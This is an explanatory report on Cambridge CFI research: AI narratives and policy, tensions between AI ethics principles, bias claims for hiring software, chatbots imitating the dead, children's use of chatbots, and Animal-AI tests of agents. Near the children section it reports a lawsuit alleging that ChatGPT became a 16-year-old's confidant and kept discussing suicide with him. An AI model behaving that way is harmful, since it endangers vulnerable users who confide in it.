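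Dihal has since become a lecturer at Imperial College London. CFI continued its cross-cultural work with the University of Bonn, and in 2023 the first conference in a series on intercultural AI ethics drew more than 100 people to Cambridge and over 500 more online, according to the proceedings announcement for the *Many Worlds of AI Conference*.

### Whether stories change policy or design

Cambridge made its best case for the influence of the AI Narratives project in a national assessment of university research. REF 2021's *Impact case study database* contains the submission, which has several examples:

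- The team spoke to the House of Lords committee on AI in 2017. Its chair called their contribution "revelatory" and said the committee had not previously considered how fiction affects public opinion in this way.
- The AI Council, which advised the British government, set up a working group on narratives. Its chair said that the project had directly influenced this decision.
- DeepMind used an essay by Cave and Dihal to frame a discussion on public debate about AI.
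- Boeing paid about £92,000 for research on how people imagine aircraft that fly themselves, and said the results had helped several groups in the company.

Universities write these submissions to earn good grades and funding, and the evidence is mostly letters from people who already liked the work. Tabitha Goldstaub, the chair of the AI Council, had spoken at the project's last workshop. Even so, officials and companies clearly listened.

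But that is evidence about researchers' influence, and the centre's claim is about the influence of stories. A committee can also find a false theory revelatory. The Lords concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", but could not show that films were the cause.

Better evidence comes from cases in which a story reached a particular decision-maker. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film prompted him to ask his most senior general whether this could happen. He learned that the danger was real, and in 1984 he signed a directive on computer security. In 2023 President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, some months before he signed his executive order on AI. An adviser, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film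 had given Biden more to worry about, but Biden was already concerned and would probably have signed the order anyway.

The link between stories and the design of AI is sometimes explicit. When OpenAI introduced a more natural speaking voice for ChatGPT in 2024, its head, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with a computer's voice. Scarlett Johansson, who played that voice, said Altman had earlier asked her to record one for the company. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal says that a long US Navy report cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented for his stories mostly to show how they go wrong. The citation doesn't prove that the Navy designed anything differently.

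Researchers at MIT have found direct evidence that what people hear about a machine can change how they experience it, at least for the length of an experiment. In a study published in 2023, they told some people that a chatbot cared about their welfare, others that it did not, and others that it was manipulative. All of them used the same kind of program, but those who expected it to care found it more trustworthy.

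*Scary Robots* provides some evidence against the idea that familiar stories cause fear, though it does not make this argument itself. If familiar stories cause fear, the best-known scenarios should worry people most. Only 20% had heard of the idea that people might come to prefer machines to one another, yet 51% were concerned about it, more than were concerned about the far better-known uprising. Across the eight scenarios, there is almost no relation between how many people had heard of an idea and how many it worried. Eight scenarios are too few to settle the question. A better test would compare people who knew a particular story with people who did not, but the published results do not include that comparison.

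Hermann (2020), in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, urged caution for a different reason. A robot in a film is often a device for writing about slavery, loneliness or grief, and audiences may understand this, so someone who enjoys *Blade Runner* doesn't necessarily take it as a forecast.

The comparison with Japan could test the central claim, though not simply. Cave and colleagues report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. Friendly stories may be the cause. But Japan also has an ageing population, a shortage of workers and large robot manufacturers, any of which could make people welcome robots and lead writers to produce friendly stories about them. If attitudes followed these conditions, and were the same in countries with similar economies but different stories, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

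The 2018 team had only interviews in which AI researchers said that fiction mattered to them, so it recommended a large survey to find out whether science fiction had affected researchers' choice of career, their research and their views on ethics. The survey would have to include scientists who read no science fiction, because if they chose the same problems as those who did, the stories had changed little.

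## Ethics of AI in use: principles, hiring software and chatbots of the dead

Several CFI researchers have studied harms that software already on sale can cause, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy, which popular stories about AI rarely cover. They set aside the dispute over whether present harms and extinction risk compete for attention, and asked what a court, an employer or a start-up should do once it has promised to use AI ethically.

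### The trouble with lists of principles

Organisations including Google, the IEEE and a House of Lords committee published lists of ethical principles for AI in 2017 and 2018. Most of the lists included the principles that AI should serve the common good, harm nobody, and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy (people's ability to run their own lives).

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, accepted that these lists were a useful start but argued that they gave little help with real decisions. Jess Whittlestone and Stephen Cave wrote the paper with two Cambridge philosophers of science, Rune Nyrup and Anna Alexandrova. They borrowed much of the argument from medical ethics, where people had been using four similar principles, and complaining about them, for decades. They saw three problems:

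- **People understand the same word differently.** Almost everyone is in favour of fairness, but there are deep political disagreements about what it requires.
- **Most principles are too general.** People of nearly any ideology can claim to work for "the benefit of humanity". A promise not to build autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold a company to, but it concerns only one industry and has many opponents.
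- **Principles conflict.** The Lords committee wrote that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Some programs diagnose illness more accurately than doctors, though nobody can fully explain their results. A hospital that followed the committee's rule might let patients die whom it could have saved.

Google later illustrated the second problem. Its 2018 principles included a promise not to develop AI for weapons, and journalists noticed at once when the company dropped it in February 2025. Nobody could have told if Google had abandoned its aim of being "socially beneficial", because almost any product fits that description.

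Whittlestone and colleagues worried that a list of principles can look like the result of a serious debate when its signatories have only postponed the debate. They wanted people in AI ethics to look for "tensions", cases where achieving one important value or goal appears to require giving up another.

### Four tensions

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, commissioned a longer report on the same idea. According to the Centre, the foundation wanted it to inform the strategy of the new Ada Lovelace Institute. The team, which now included Kanta Dihal, reviewed more than 100 academic papers and held three workshops with at least 20 experts each. The resulting roadmap for research, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), focuses on four tensions and gives an invented case for each.

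| What AI offers | What it may threaten | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate decisions | Fair and equal treatment | A court uses a program that wrongly labels black defendants high-risk more often than white ones |
| Personalised services | Solidarity and citizenship | An insurer predicts each customer's needs so well that better-off people stop supporting public services |
| Better and more efficient services | Privacy and control over personal information | A hospital short of money gives a company its patients' records in return for a diagnostic program |
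| Convenience | Self-actualisation and dignity | An assistant translates, answers questions and makes art so well that people stop practising these skills |

The last case was a thought experiment in 2019, but it now comes close to describing an ordinary chatbot.

The first case is based on a real one. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk.

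This can happen even if the program seems to treat everyone alike. Suppose there are 100 defendants in group A, of whom 50 will reoffend, and 100 in group B, of whom 20 will. In both groups, the program identifies 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend.

In group A it labels 50 people high-risk and is wrong about 10 of them. In group B it labels 20 and is wrong about 4. But group A has only 50 people who will not reoffend, while group B has 80. A person who will not reoffend therefore has a 20% chance of being wrongly labeled high-risk in group A and a 5% chance in group B.

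The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, whose work the roadmap cites, described the general relation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the program identifies. If v and s are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the high-risk labels are never wrong. A judge may want the labels to be equally reliable for both groups, and a defendant may want people who don't reoffend to have the same chance of being wrongly labelled high-risk in either group. Both are reasonable ideas of fairness, but when reoffending rates differ, an imperfect program can't satisfy both while identifying the same share of reoffenders in each group.

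### Which conflicts are real

In the roadmap, Whittlestone and colleagues distinguished three kinds of conflict, because each needs a different response. The clash between the two ideas of fairness is a true dilemma. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as any remain, somebody has to decide which idea of fairness matters more.

A **dilemma in practice** comes from the limits of current technology or resources. For example, a medical program may be less accurate for a minority because its developers had few records from that group. With more records, they might make it accurate for everyone. Until then, a hospital must either use a program that serves some patients worse or make all its patients wait for a better one.

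In a **false dilemma**, there is another option that nobody has properly considered. A company may say it has to sacrifice privacy, for example, when it hasn't looked for a way to avoid doing so. The paper on principles mentions a conflict between privacy and better care at the Royal Free Hospital in London, which shared patients' data with DeepMind to improve the early diagnosis of kidney injury. The British data regulator ruled in 2017 that the hospital had broken the law. The commissioner said innovation did not have to come at the expense of privacy, so she evidently thought the dilemma was at least partly false.

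Economists would often approach true dilemmas by adding up the costs and benefits. Whittlestone and colleagues thought this could help but should not settle the matter, because the numbers can hide disputed value judgements and pricing something can change how people feel about it. They preferred to have groups of citizens discuss the options with help from experts. The result might be imperfect, but officials should be able to defend it in public.

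However, most members of such a group might accept a program that works well for them and badly for a minority. The roadmap requires any compromise to respect the rights of the people it affects, which would protect the minority. But someone must then decide what those rights are and which take priority, which is much the same problem as interpreting a list of principles.

It is hard to tell how much the roadmap influenced its intended reader, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which discussed it within about a month of publication. The institute's later survey asked about particular uses of AI and compared different groups of people. The roadmap had recommended this sort of research, but the institute could easily have thought of it without the roadmap.

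The four tensions also depend on the technology delivering the benefit in the first column of the table. A court has no reason to trade fairness for accuracy if the program isn't accurate. Whittlestone and colleagues did ask for better evidence about what AI can do, and two of their colleagues soon examined an industry where that evidence was badly lacking.

### What sellers of hiring software promised

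In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth studied companies that sell AI for choosing job applicants. Both worked at CFI and Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies, and Mackereth now publishes as Kerry McInerney. They focused on HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, whose products analysed video interviews or their transcripts. HireVue had stopped using AI to analyse video after an outside audit and was analysing applicants' words instead.

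The software scores applicants on the "Big Five" personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which psychologists usually measure with a questionnaire. Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color". The company said it compared average scores between groups and would correct any significant difference that came from group membership. Censia, which sells a related product, offered an "anonymous mode" that hides names and signs of gender or race, though it admitted this could not eliminate bias.

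Employers were interested in AI hiring software because they received more applications than their staff could read and were under pressure to hire a more diverse workforce. In a survey of 500 medium-sized organisations in five countries, 24% said they already used AI in recruitment.

Drage and Mackereth searched the companies' websites and white papers for "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", and analysed the passages they found. Their main objection was that a programmer cannot delete race and gender as if they were separate pieces of information, because they affect which schools people attend, what jobs they have held, how they speak and how others judge their manner. Amazon, for example, had abandoned an experimental program for sorting CVs after the program picked up indirect signs of gender and penalised women.

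They made three further criticisms:

- An employer that relies on software to increase diversity may neglect the workplace culture that keeps people out or drives them away.
- The idea that a face reveals character has an ugly history. In the early twentieth century Katherine Blackford advised American employers to judge applicants by their features, a method with roots in racist pseudoscience.
- The software helps to create the "ideal candidate" it supposedly finds. If developers train it on a company's present staff, it will favour people who resemble them, and applicants will learn to behave as it rewards.

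The first objection is convincing against a company that only hides names and photographs, but less convincing against Retorio's comparison of average scores, which requires knowing people's race and gender. Equal averages are one possible test of fairness, but a program can pass it and still be less accurate for one group. Drage and Mackereth devote more of their criticism to Retorio's outdated racial vocabulary than to this method.

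Their appeal to quantum physics is also weak. They cite the physicist Karen Barad on experiments in which the apparatus affects what it observes, and conclude that hiring software likewise shapes the traits it is said to detect. Applicants do change their behaviour for an interview, but they do so for ordinary social reasons, and experiments on particles add nothing to that explanation.

Supporters of the software point out in The Naked Scientists' *Recruiting using AI* (2022) that traditional interviews are biased too. An employer has to choose between imperfect methods, so it needs to know whether the software does better than its own managers. Drage and Mackereth studied what companies said about their products, but did not test the products or compare them with human interviewers. They accept that such tools might help some employers hire a more diverse workforce.

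### The Personality Machine

Drage and Mackereth also worked with Cambridge computer science undergraduates, who built an imitation of this software that anyone could try. According to the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine by Group Lima*, users can see their Big Five scores change when they alter the lighting, put on glasses or apply a filter.

Euan Ong, one of the students, explained in the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue* that a program trained on pictures of people with known personality scores may pick up accidental patterns, such as a link between a trait and the brightness of the image. He called the machine "a toy version of the sorts of models we believe are used in practice".

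The demonstration shows that a program of this general kind can produce precise-looking scores that depend on the room's lighting. The students had no access to the companies' programs, so they couldn't establish whether any commercial product has the same fault. A company could reply that it has more data and better engineers.

Reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting had already tested a real product, Retorio's software, with an actor in 2021. They found that glasses lowered the actor's score for conscientiousness and a headscarf lowered the score for neuroticism. The software rated another test subject as much more conscientious with a bookshelf or a picture in the background. These results are strong evidence against any claim that the software measures only the applicant, since one clear counterexample is enough to refute it.

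The tests are weaker evidence that the scores are worthless. A noisy measurement can still be right more often than chance, and human interviewers may also favour candidates with bookshelves behind them. Drage and Mackereth acknowledge that the tests also didn't establish that Retorio's software was biased against any ethnic group.

To test whether the scores reflect personality, researchers need many interviews and an independent measure of each person's personality. For *Personality Predictions from Automated Video Interviews*, David Stillwell, also at Cambridge, and his colleagues collected 694 video interviews and the speakers' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. They then tested how well a program could predict those answers from words, faces and other features. Even if the predictions were accurate, an employer would not know from them who will do the job well, because finding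 that out requires following people after they start work.

### What regulators and courts have done

Drage and Mackereth thought the law covered too little. An Illinois act that took effect in 2020 made employers explain what kinds of characteristics an AI was assessing, but only in video interviews. Legislators have since gone further:

- **New York City** began enforcing a law in July 2023 under which employers must have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias every year and must publish a summary.
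- **The European Union** classed recruitment software as high-risk in its AI Act of 2024, which brings duties on accuracy, records and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. A ban on using AI to infer people's emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.
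- **Illinois** extended its civil rights law in January 2026 to discrimination by AI in hiring, and specifically forbade employers to use postcodes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic.

The Illinois rule on postcodes addresses the problem of indirect signs that Drage and Mackereth described. New York's audits also give their argument some support, because an auditor must know applicants' sex and race to compare how often a tool selects each group. But the audits do not test whether a tool chooses good employees, so one that picked applicants at random would probably pass. The European rules are better in this respect because they also cover accuracy. However, a company might argue that software which infers personality falls outside their ban on inferring emotions.

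The most important court case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications through its system. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, and in May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they suggest that a seller can't always leave the legal risk to its customers.

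### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska studied "deadbots", or "griefbots", which are chatbots that imitate a dead person using that person's messages, recordings and other data. The business was still small, whereas the hiring software that Drage and Mackereth studied was already in wide use. In 2021 the press reported on a man who had used the website Project December to talk to a simulation of his dead fiancée. OpenAI reportedly cut off the site's access to its model because the site had broken safety rules, but Project December continued with its own technology.

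Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, thought earlier writers had mostly considered either the dead or the bereaved, and had neglected the relations between them. They separated three roles:

- The **data donor** is the person whom the chatbot imitates.
- The **data recipient** has the donor's messages or recordings after the death.
- The **service interactant** is the person who is meant to talk to the chatbot.

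One person can have two of these roles, as when a widow uploads her husband's emails and then talks to the resulting chatbot. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska invented three companies, with slogans and mock advertisements, to find out how the interests of people in the three roles might conflict. Designers call this method design fiction. The companies' products were all technically possible and legal at the time.

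**MaNana** imitates dead grandmothers. Bianca uploads messages from her grandmother Laura and chooses the free version, which includes advertising. One evening, while she is making carbonara from Laura's recipe, the chatbot suggests she order it from a delivery service. Bianca feels she has insulted Laura's memory, but the app lets her delete only her own account, not the chatbot.

Laura never agreed to any of this, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska argue that the dead keep a claim to dignity. They want companies to ask customers, for example, whether the dead person ever spoke about how they would like to be remembered. They also want companies to offer a respectful way to "retire" a chatbot, and to retire it automatically after a long period without use.

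**Paren't** is for bereaved children. Anna, who is dying, trains a chatbot to comfort her eight-year-old son, Sam. After her death, it tells Sam that she will always be there for him, then begins to describe meeting him in person. Both parents consented and meant well, but Sam is confused. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose limiting access to adults and clearly warning users about the technology's risks and limits.

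**Stay** lets people prepare a chatbot of themselves. Henry, aged 67, secretly makes one for his adult children and pays for 20 years of service. His son ignores the invitation and receives a stream of messages, some from the chatbot. His daughter finds the chatbot comforting at first, then exhausting. The company refuses to switch it off because its contract was with Henry. The proposed remedy is mutual consent, meaning the living must agree before the service contacts them and must be able to leave later.

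Others had suggested stricter rules. Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi wanted to ban people from recreating relatives and friends without the dead person's consent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska thought this impractical, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. Nora Freya Lindemann proposed regulating deadbots as medical devices. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska thought this too restrictive, and also too narrow, because it would cover only products meant to help with grief, and Bianca, for instance, had finished grieving and just missed her grandmother.

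The proposal that both sides should consent is weakest where the donor has already died. If nobody can check whether Laura agreed, the only safeguard is a few questions that Bianca can answer as she likes. In the Stay scenario, the children could refuse to take part under the proposed rules, but it is less clear whether they could have the chatbot deleted against their father's wishes. That may be what the roadmap calls a true dilemma.

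Real products have become more like the fictional ones. Dazed's *How AI is changing the face of grief* describes 2wai, an app launched in 2025 that attracted wide attention with an advertisement showing a grandson talking to his dead grandmother. Nowaczyk-Basińska said in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones* that most of the companies making such products are in the United States.

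There is still little evidence about how these simulations affect grieving people. In 2024, Lottie Hayton wrote about trying simulations of both her parents. She liked recognising her father's voice and her mother's smile but found the differences distressing. She gave up and spent more time with her friends. One person's account can't establish how common this is, but as in the scenarios, the same product brought both comfort and distress.

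Hollanek told the Polish news agency PAP that the industry was largely unregulated, according to Polskie Radio (2025). European data protection law, for example, does not cover the dead. China may become an exception, since its internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike chatbots in December 2025 that would forbid companies from simulating the relatives of elderly users. The ban would be stricter than anything Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska proposed, and it would protect elderly users, whom they barely discuss.

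### Children and the "empathy gap"

Sam's story is fiction, but children already confide in ordinary chatbots. Nomisha Kurian, an education researcher and associate fellow of CFI, published a study of the risks in 2024. Kurian calls the main one the "empathy gap". A chatbot can produce sympathetic sentences because it has learned which words usually go together, but it has no feelings and may respond badly when a child says something unusual or upsetting.

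Adults can make the same mistake about a friendly machine, but young children are less likely to distinguish firmly between people and AI. In one experiment that Kurian cites, children revealed more about their mental health to a small humanoid robot than to a human interviewer, apparently because they did not expect to get into trouble. This trust could help a child who has told nobody else about abuse, but the child could also get a poor answer while no adult knows about the abuse.

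Parents may not know about these conversations. The University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’* cites a finding by the non-profit Common Sense Media that 50% of students aged 12 to 18 had used ChatGPT for school, but only 26% of parents knew their child had. Kurian believes AI can be "an incredible ally" for children if companies design it for them, and she doesn't want to keep children away from it. Her recommendations for developers, schools, parents and governments include having a human step in when something goes wrong and involving children in design.

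In Kurian's best-known example, from 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge, and it told her to touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. The girl's mother stopped her. Kurian acknowledges that Alexa did not use a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) at the time. Her example of mental-health chatbots that failed to understand reports of child sexual abuse is from 2018. These cases show that companies released products without properly considering children, but they are poor evidence about the systems children use now.

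Newer models rarely misunderstand a child so crudely, and more recent complaints concern chatbots that are too good at keeping a conversation going. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and had continued to discuss suicide with him. If they are right, the chatbot's fluent sympathy was part of the danger, and his case fits Kurian's theory better than the Alexa case does.

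Children are also starting to use AI younger. Şahin, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, attributes this partly to toys with built-in AI. Lawmakers and companies have begun to respond. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Character.AI, a popular companion service, stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s in November 2025. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska had proposed a similar age limit for deadbots.

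Kurian advised a British government team whose work informed the Department for Education's safety standards for generative AI, according to *Dr Nomisha Kurian*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. She has since moved to the University of Warwick.

### How these researchers could be wrong

The researchers on these projects analysed concepts, examined sales material, invented products or collected cases from other people's work, and no project relied mainly on an experiment. These methods are quick and cheap, which is useful when a product can reach millions of users before a long study is finished. But they also make it easy for researchers to find what they expect to find.

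Whittlestone and colleagues defined a tension so broadly that almost any disagreement about AI would qualify, because they included conflicts that are only apparent. Their practical claim is easier to test. Several ethics committees could consider the same difficult cases, half using a list of principles and half using the roadmap's method. If the committees using the method did not reach clearer or better-supported decisions, it would have failed at its main purpose. Researchers can also refute a claim that two goals are in tension by building a system that achieves both. The roadmap cites work by Zoubin Ghahramani, Adrian Weller and a colleague that tries to do this for accuracy and transparency.

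Drage and Mackereth chose their three companies partly because journalists had already exposed problems with the products, so the three are not a fair sample of how well such software works. They also looked briefly at ten other video-interview tools and found that five claimed to reduce bias without giving evidence, so such claims are probably common. A trial could randomly assign applicants to software or human interviewers, then compare who got the jobs and how they performed. If the software chose a more diverse group who did the work equally well, employers would have good reason to ignore the warning. Drage and Mackereth could still say that the companies misunderstand race and gender, because that claim depends on what the words mean rather than on who gets hired.

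Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska used design fiction, in which the writers decide what happens. They wrote three stories in which something goes wrong, but could have written three in which a chatbot helped a family through a bad year. The stories show that certain harms are possible and that current law would not prevent them, but not that the harms are likely. A study that followed bereaved adults with and without deadbots for a year or two would be far more informative. An experiment on grieving children would be harder to justify, so the case for an age limit may have to rest on caution for some time.

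Kurian's claim is the easiest to check, because researchers can test chatbots without involving a child. They could write several hundred messages like those children send, including hints of abuse or self-harm, and have child-protection specialists grade the replies without knowing which chatbot produced them. Companies change their models every few months, so researchers would have to keep repeating the test.

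## Animal-AI: testing machines with tasks from animal psychology

A chatbot could give good replies to several hundred test messages and still respond badly to a child who describes the same worry in unfamiliar words. Most tests of AI have this weakness, because a system may find an easier way to score well than using the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers in CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme looked to the study of animals for a remedy.

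When the Animal-AI project began, AI's most famous successes were beating people at chess, Go and many Atari games. But Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues pointed out in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) that developers usually tested such programs on the tasks they had been trained on, or on very similar ones. A program that played a game better than any human could fail when the rules changed slightly.

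Comparative psychologists, who study minds across species, had struggled with such shortcuts for a century. Their standard warning is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading tiny movements by his questioners instead of calculating.

Beyret and colleagues describe three rules that experimenters now follow. Apart from the ability under study, a task should need only basic abilities that the animal certainly has, such as walking and wanting food. The animal should not be able to do well without the ability under study. The experimenter should also remove any other clues the animal could use. For example, a rat in an eight-armed maze can collect food efficiently by remembering which arms it has visited, but it might also follow its own scent, so the experimenter has to mask the smell.

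*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes two more precautions that experimenters take when testing animals. They vary the apparatus so that an animal can't succeed by repeating a sequence of movements, and they often record only its first attempt at something new. AI developers, by contrast, tended to let a system practise on many versions of the test.

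### An arena with food and walls

In 2019 the group released Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory built with video-game software. Its creators included Matthew Crosby of Imperial and four members of the original Kinds of Intelligence project: Marta Halina, Lucy Cheke, Murray Shanahan and José Hernández-Orallo.

The agent is a ball in a fenced square arena 40 times as wide as itself. It sees through a single camera, and it can only turn and move forwards or backwards. Experimenters furnish the arena with a few kinds of object:

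- **Food:** Green and yellow balls add to the agent's score. A green ball also ends the test, so an agent that wants both should take the yellow one first.
- **Hazards:** Red balls and red patches of floor cost points and end the test. Orange patches drain the score for as long as the agent stays on them.
- **Fixed objects:** These are ramps, walls and tunnels. The walls and tunnels can be transparent.
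- **Movable objects:** The agent can push boxes and L- or U-shaped blocks, and sometimes has to use them as tools.

The score starts at zero and falls by 1/T at each step, where T is the number of steps allowed. An agent that finds food worth 2 points halfway through the allowed steps scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The steady loss replaces hunger, which experimenters often rely on to make an animal hurry. The agent passes if its final score is above a threshold, which the designers usually set so that the agent has to collect all the food it can.

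Transparent walls let researchers copy a well-known test of self-control. In the original, the experimenter puts food in a clear tube with openings at the sides. An animal that heads straight for the food bumps into the tube. To succeed, it must first move away from food it can see.

### How to test for object permanence

Object permanence is the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested for it with three kinds of task. One of them copies an experiment on young chicks, and in its hardest version it goes as follows:

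1. The program holds the agent still while food starts to roll from the centre of the arena towards one side.
2. The lights go out before the food has come closer to one side than the other.
3. When the lights return, the food is behind a wall and the agent can move.
4. The agent has to work out where the food is from the direction in which it was rolling, or from the fact that only one wall is big enough to hide it.

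In the cup task, the agent watches food fall into one of three walled enclosures. It can climb a ramp into any of them but can't get out, so it can choose only once. In the grid task, the food drops into one of up to 12 holes in the floor.

Each task has a control version with a similar layout, in which the food stays visible because the walls are transparent or missing, or the holes are shallow. If an agent also fails the control, it may have trouble steering or seeing, so the test can't show whether it has object permanence.

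Using the tasks together also helps expose shortcuts that work on only some of them. An agent that goes to the place where it last saw food can pass the cup and grid tasks, but this rule fails in the blackout. An agent that always looks behind the biggest wall can pass many of the rolling tasks, but this rule doesn't help with the cups, whose walls are the same size, or the grid, which has no walls.

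As a further check, Voudouris and colleagues wrote a simple program that approaches any food it sees, avoids red and goes round walls. It has no memory, so a learning agent has to beat it before anyone should credit that agent with object permanence. They compared the program with 30 children aged four to seven and ten agents trained by reinforcement learning. Five agents used PPO, a common algorithm, and five used the newer Dreamer-v3, which builds a model of its surroundings and predicts what will happen next. The table gives the share of tests passed and includes the learning agent with the best overall score.

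| | Basic tasks | Cups: visible / hidden | Grid: visible / hidden | Rolling food: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99% | 47% / 61% | 71% / 69% | 71% / 68% |
| Program without memory | 99% | 42% / 11% | 58% / 4% | 68% / 49% |
| Best Dreamer-v3 agent | 18% | 1% / 0% | 70% / 6% | 41% / 21% |
| Random movement | 34% | 13% / 7% | 9% / 3% | 7% / 3% |

The clearest result comes from the grid, where the Dreamer-v3 agent did as well as the children when it could see the food and almost always failed when it couldn't. It scored zero when the food was hidden in the cup tests, but that result is much less informative because the agent also failed 99% of the cup tests in which the food was visible.

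The program without memory passed almost half of the hidden rolling tests, apparently by wandering round walls until it saw the food. A researcher who used only those tests, without this comparison, could easily have concluded that it had object permanence.

The agents' training was also far from ideal. A Dreamer-v3 agent trained only on the basic tasks passed 80% of them, but agents that were then trained on harder tasks passed fewer than 20%. Voudouris and colleagues therefore limited their conclusion to the training they had used.

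### The 2019 Olympics

The group had first tried tests like these on other people's agents in a public competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. In their announcement, Crosby and Beyret wrote that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and that it was "now time to tackle the easy ones".

Sixty teams worked on their agents for four months. The organisers prepared 900 secret tests, consisting of 300 tasks in three versions each. Entrants had the arena and all its objects, and could build any training tasks they liked. According to GoodAI, a Czech research company, entrants knew only the names of the test categories, brief descriptions of them and their own scores in each.

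Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called Trrrrr. He repeatedly built training arenas, watched what the agent did wrong and adjusted its rewards. For example, he gave it a small bonus for moving upwards, which taught it to look for ramps. The agents ironbar and sirius came second and third.

The competition's website, Animal-AI Olympics, lists the best score in each category. These are the main scores, excluding those for simple introductory tests. They are a historical record of what agents could do in 2019.

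| Category | What the agent has to do | Best score | Best agent | Average of top ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-mazes | Explore two arms it can't see at once | 9 of 9 | Trrrrr, cso, Juramaia | 66% |
| Y-mazes | Choose the better of two visible rewards | 61 of 69 | cso | 76% |
| Radial mazes | Search several arms efficiently | 16 of 27 | Trrrrr | 29% |
| Internal models | Carry on when the lights go out | 52 of 90 | Trrrrr | 44% |
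| Generalisation | Cope with new colours | 49 of 90 | Trrrrr | 36% |
| Delayed gratification | Wait for a larger reward | 16 of 30 | Trrrrr | 34% |
| Numerosity | Choose the larger amount of food | 45 of 90 | Three teams | 43% |
| Support and gravity | Get food that rests on other objects | 12 of 27 | ironbar, BronzeBlood | 31% |
| Detours | Go round a barrier to reach food | 12 of 36 | Trrrrr | 12% |
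| Spatial elimination | Work out the only place food can be | 7 of 27 | DeepFox | 17% |
| Object permanence | Find food that has moved out of sight | 23 of 90 | ironbar | 9% |
| Tool use | Push or pull objects to get food | 10 of 90 | DeepFox | 2% |

The numerosity scores probably don't show any ability to count, even though they are higher than those in the last few rows. Several of these tests offer two amounts of food, so an agent that always reached one of them but chose at random would pass about half the time. Crosby and colleagues also entered a very simple program that steered towards the colours of food and away from those of hazards. It passed 41% of the numerosity tests, the same as the average of the entrants who beat it overall.

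It did better than that average on support and gravity, by 41% to 31%. The organisers watched the agents and found that many ignored food in the top half of their view. These agents had apparently trained with food on the ground and learned to approach a coloured shape low in the picture rather than food in general. An ordinary test, with food on the ground as in training, would not have revealed this.

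### Children in the same arena

The organisers had assumed that people would find the tasks easy. To check this, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks, four from each of ten levels, into an online game and compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competition's agents (*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, 2022).

On average the children collected 61% of the possible points and the agents 34%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the two easiest levels, which tested finding food and choosing between visible rewards, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. Both groups did badly at using tools, though at least six children passed each of the 40 tasks. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which presents a similar arena for an agent with limbs, calls the competition's results disappointing for this reason.

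Small changes to the tasks revealed more about the agents than their average scores did. The agents were much worse at approaching food when the walls and floor were an unusual colour, although the colour was irrelevant to the task. One agent, Trrrrr, could get round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the fork, but failed when the food and the agent swapped places. An agent that understood detours should succeed in both cases.

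The comparison has flaws, some of which favour the children. They had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, and they could learn from one task to the next. Voudouris and colleagues removed participants who failed most of the easiest tasks, which excluded seven children but also many weak agents. Older children did no better overall than younger ones. Experience with joystick games seemed to matter more, so the game partly measured skill with the controls, a confounding factor of the kind that comparative psychologists try to eliminate.

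### A newer arena and a newer algorithm

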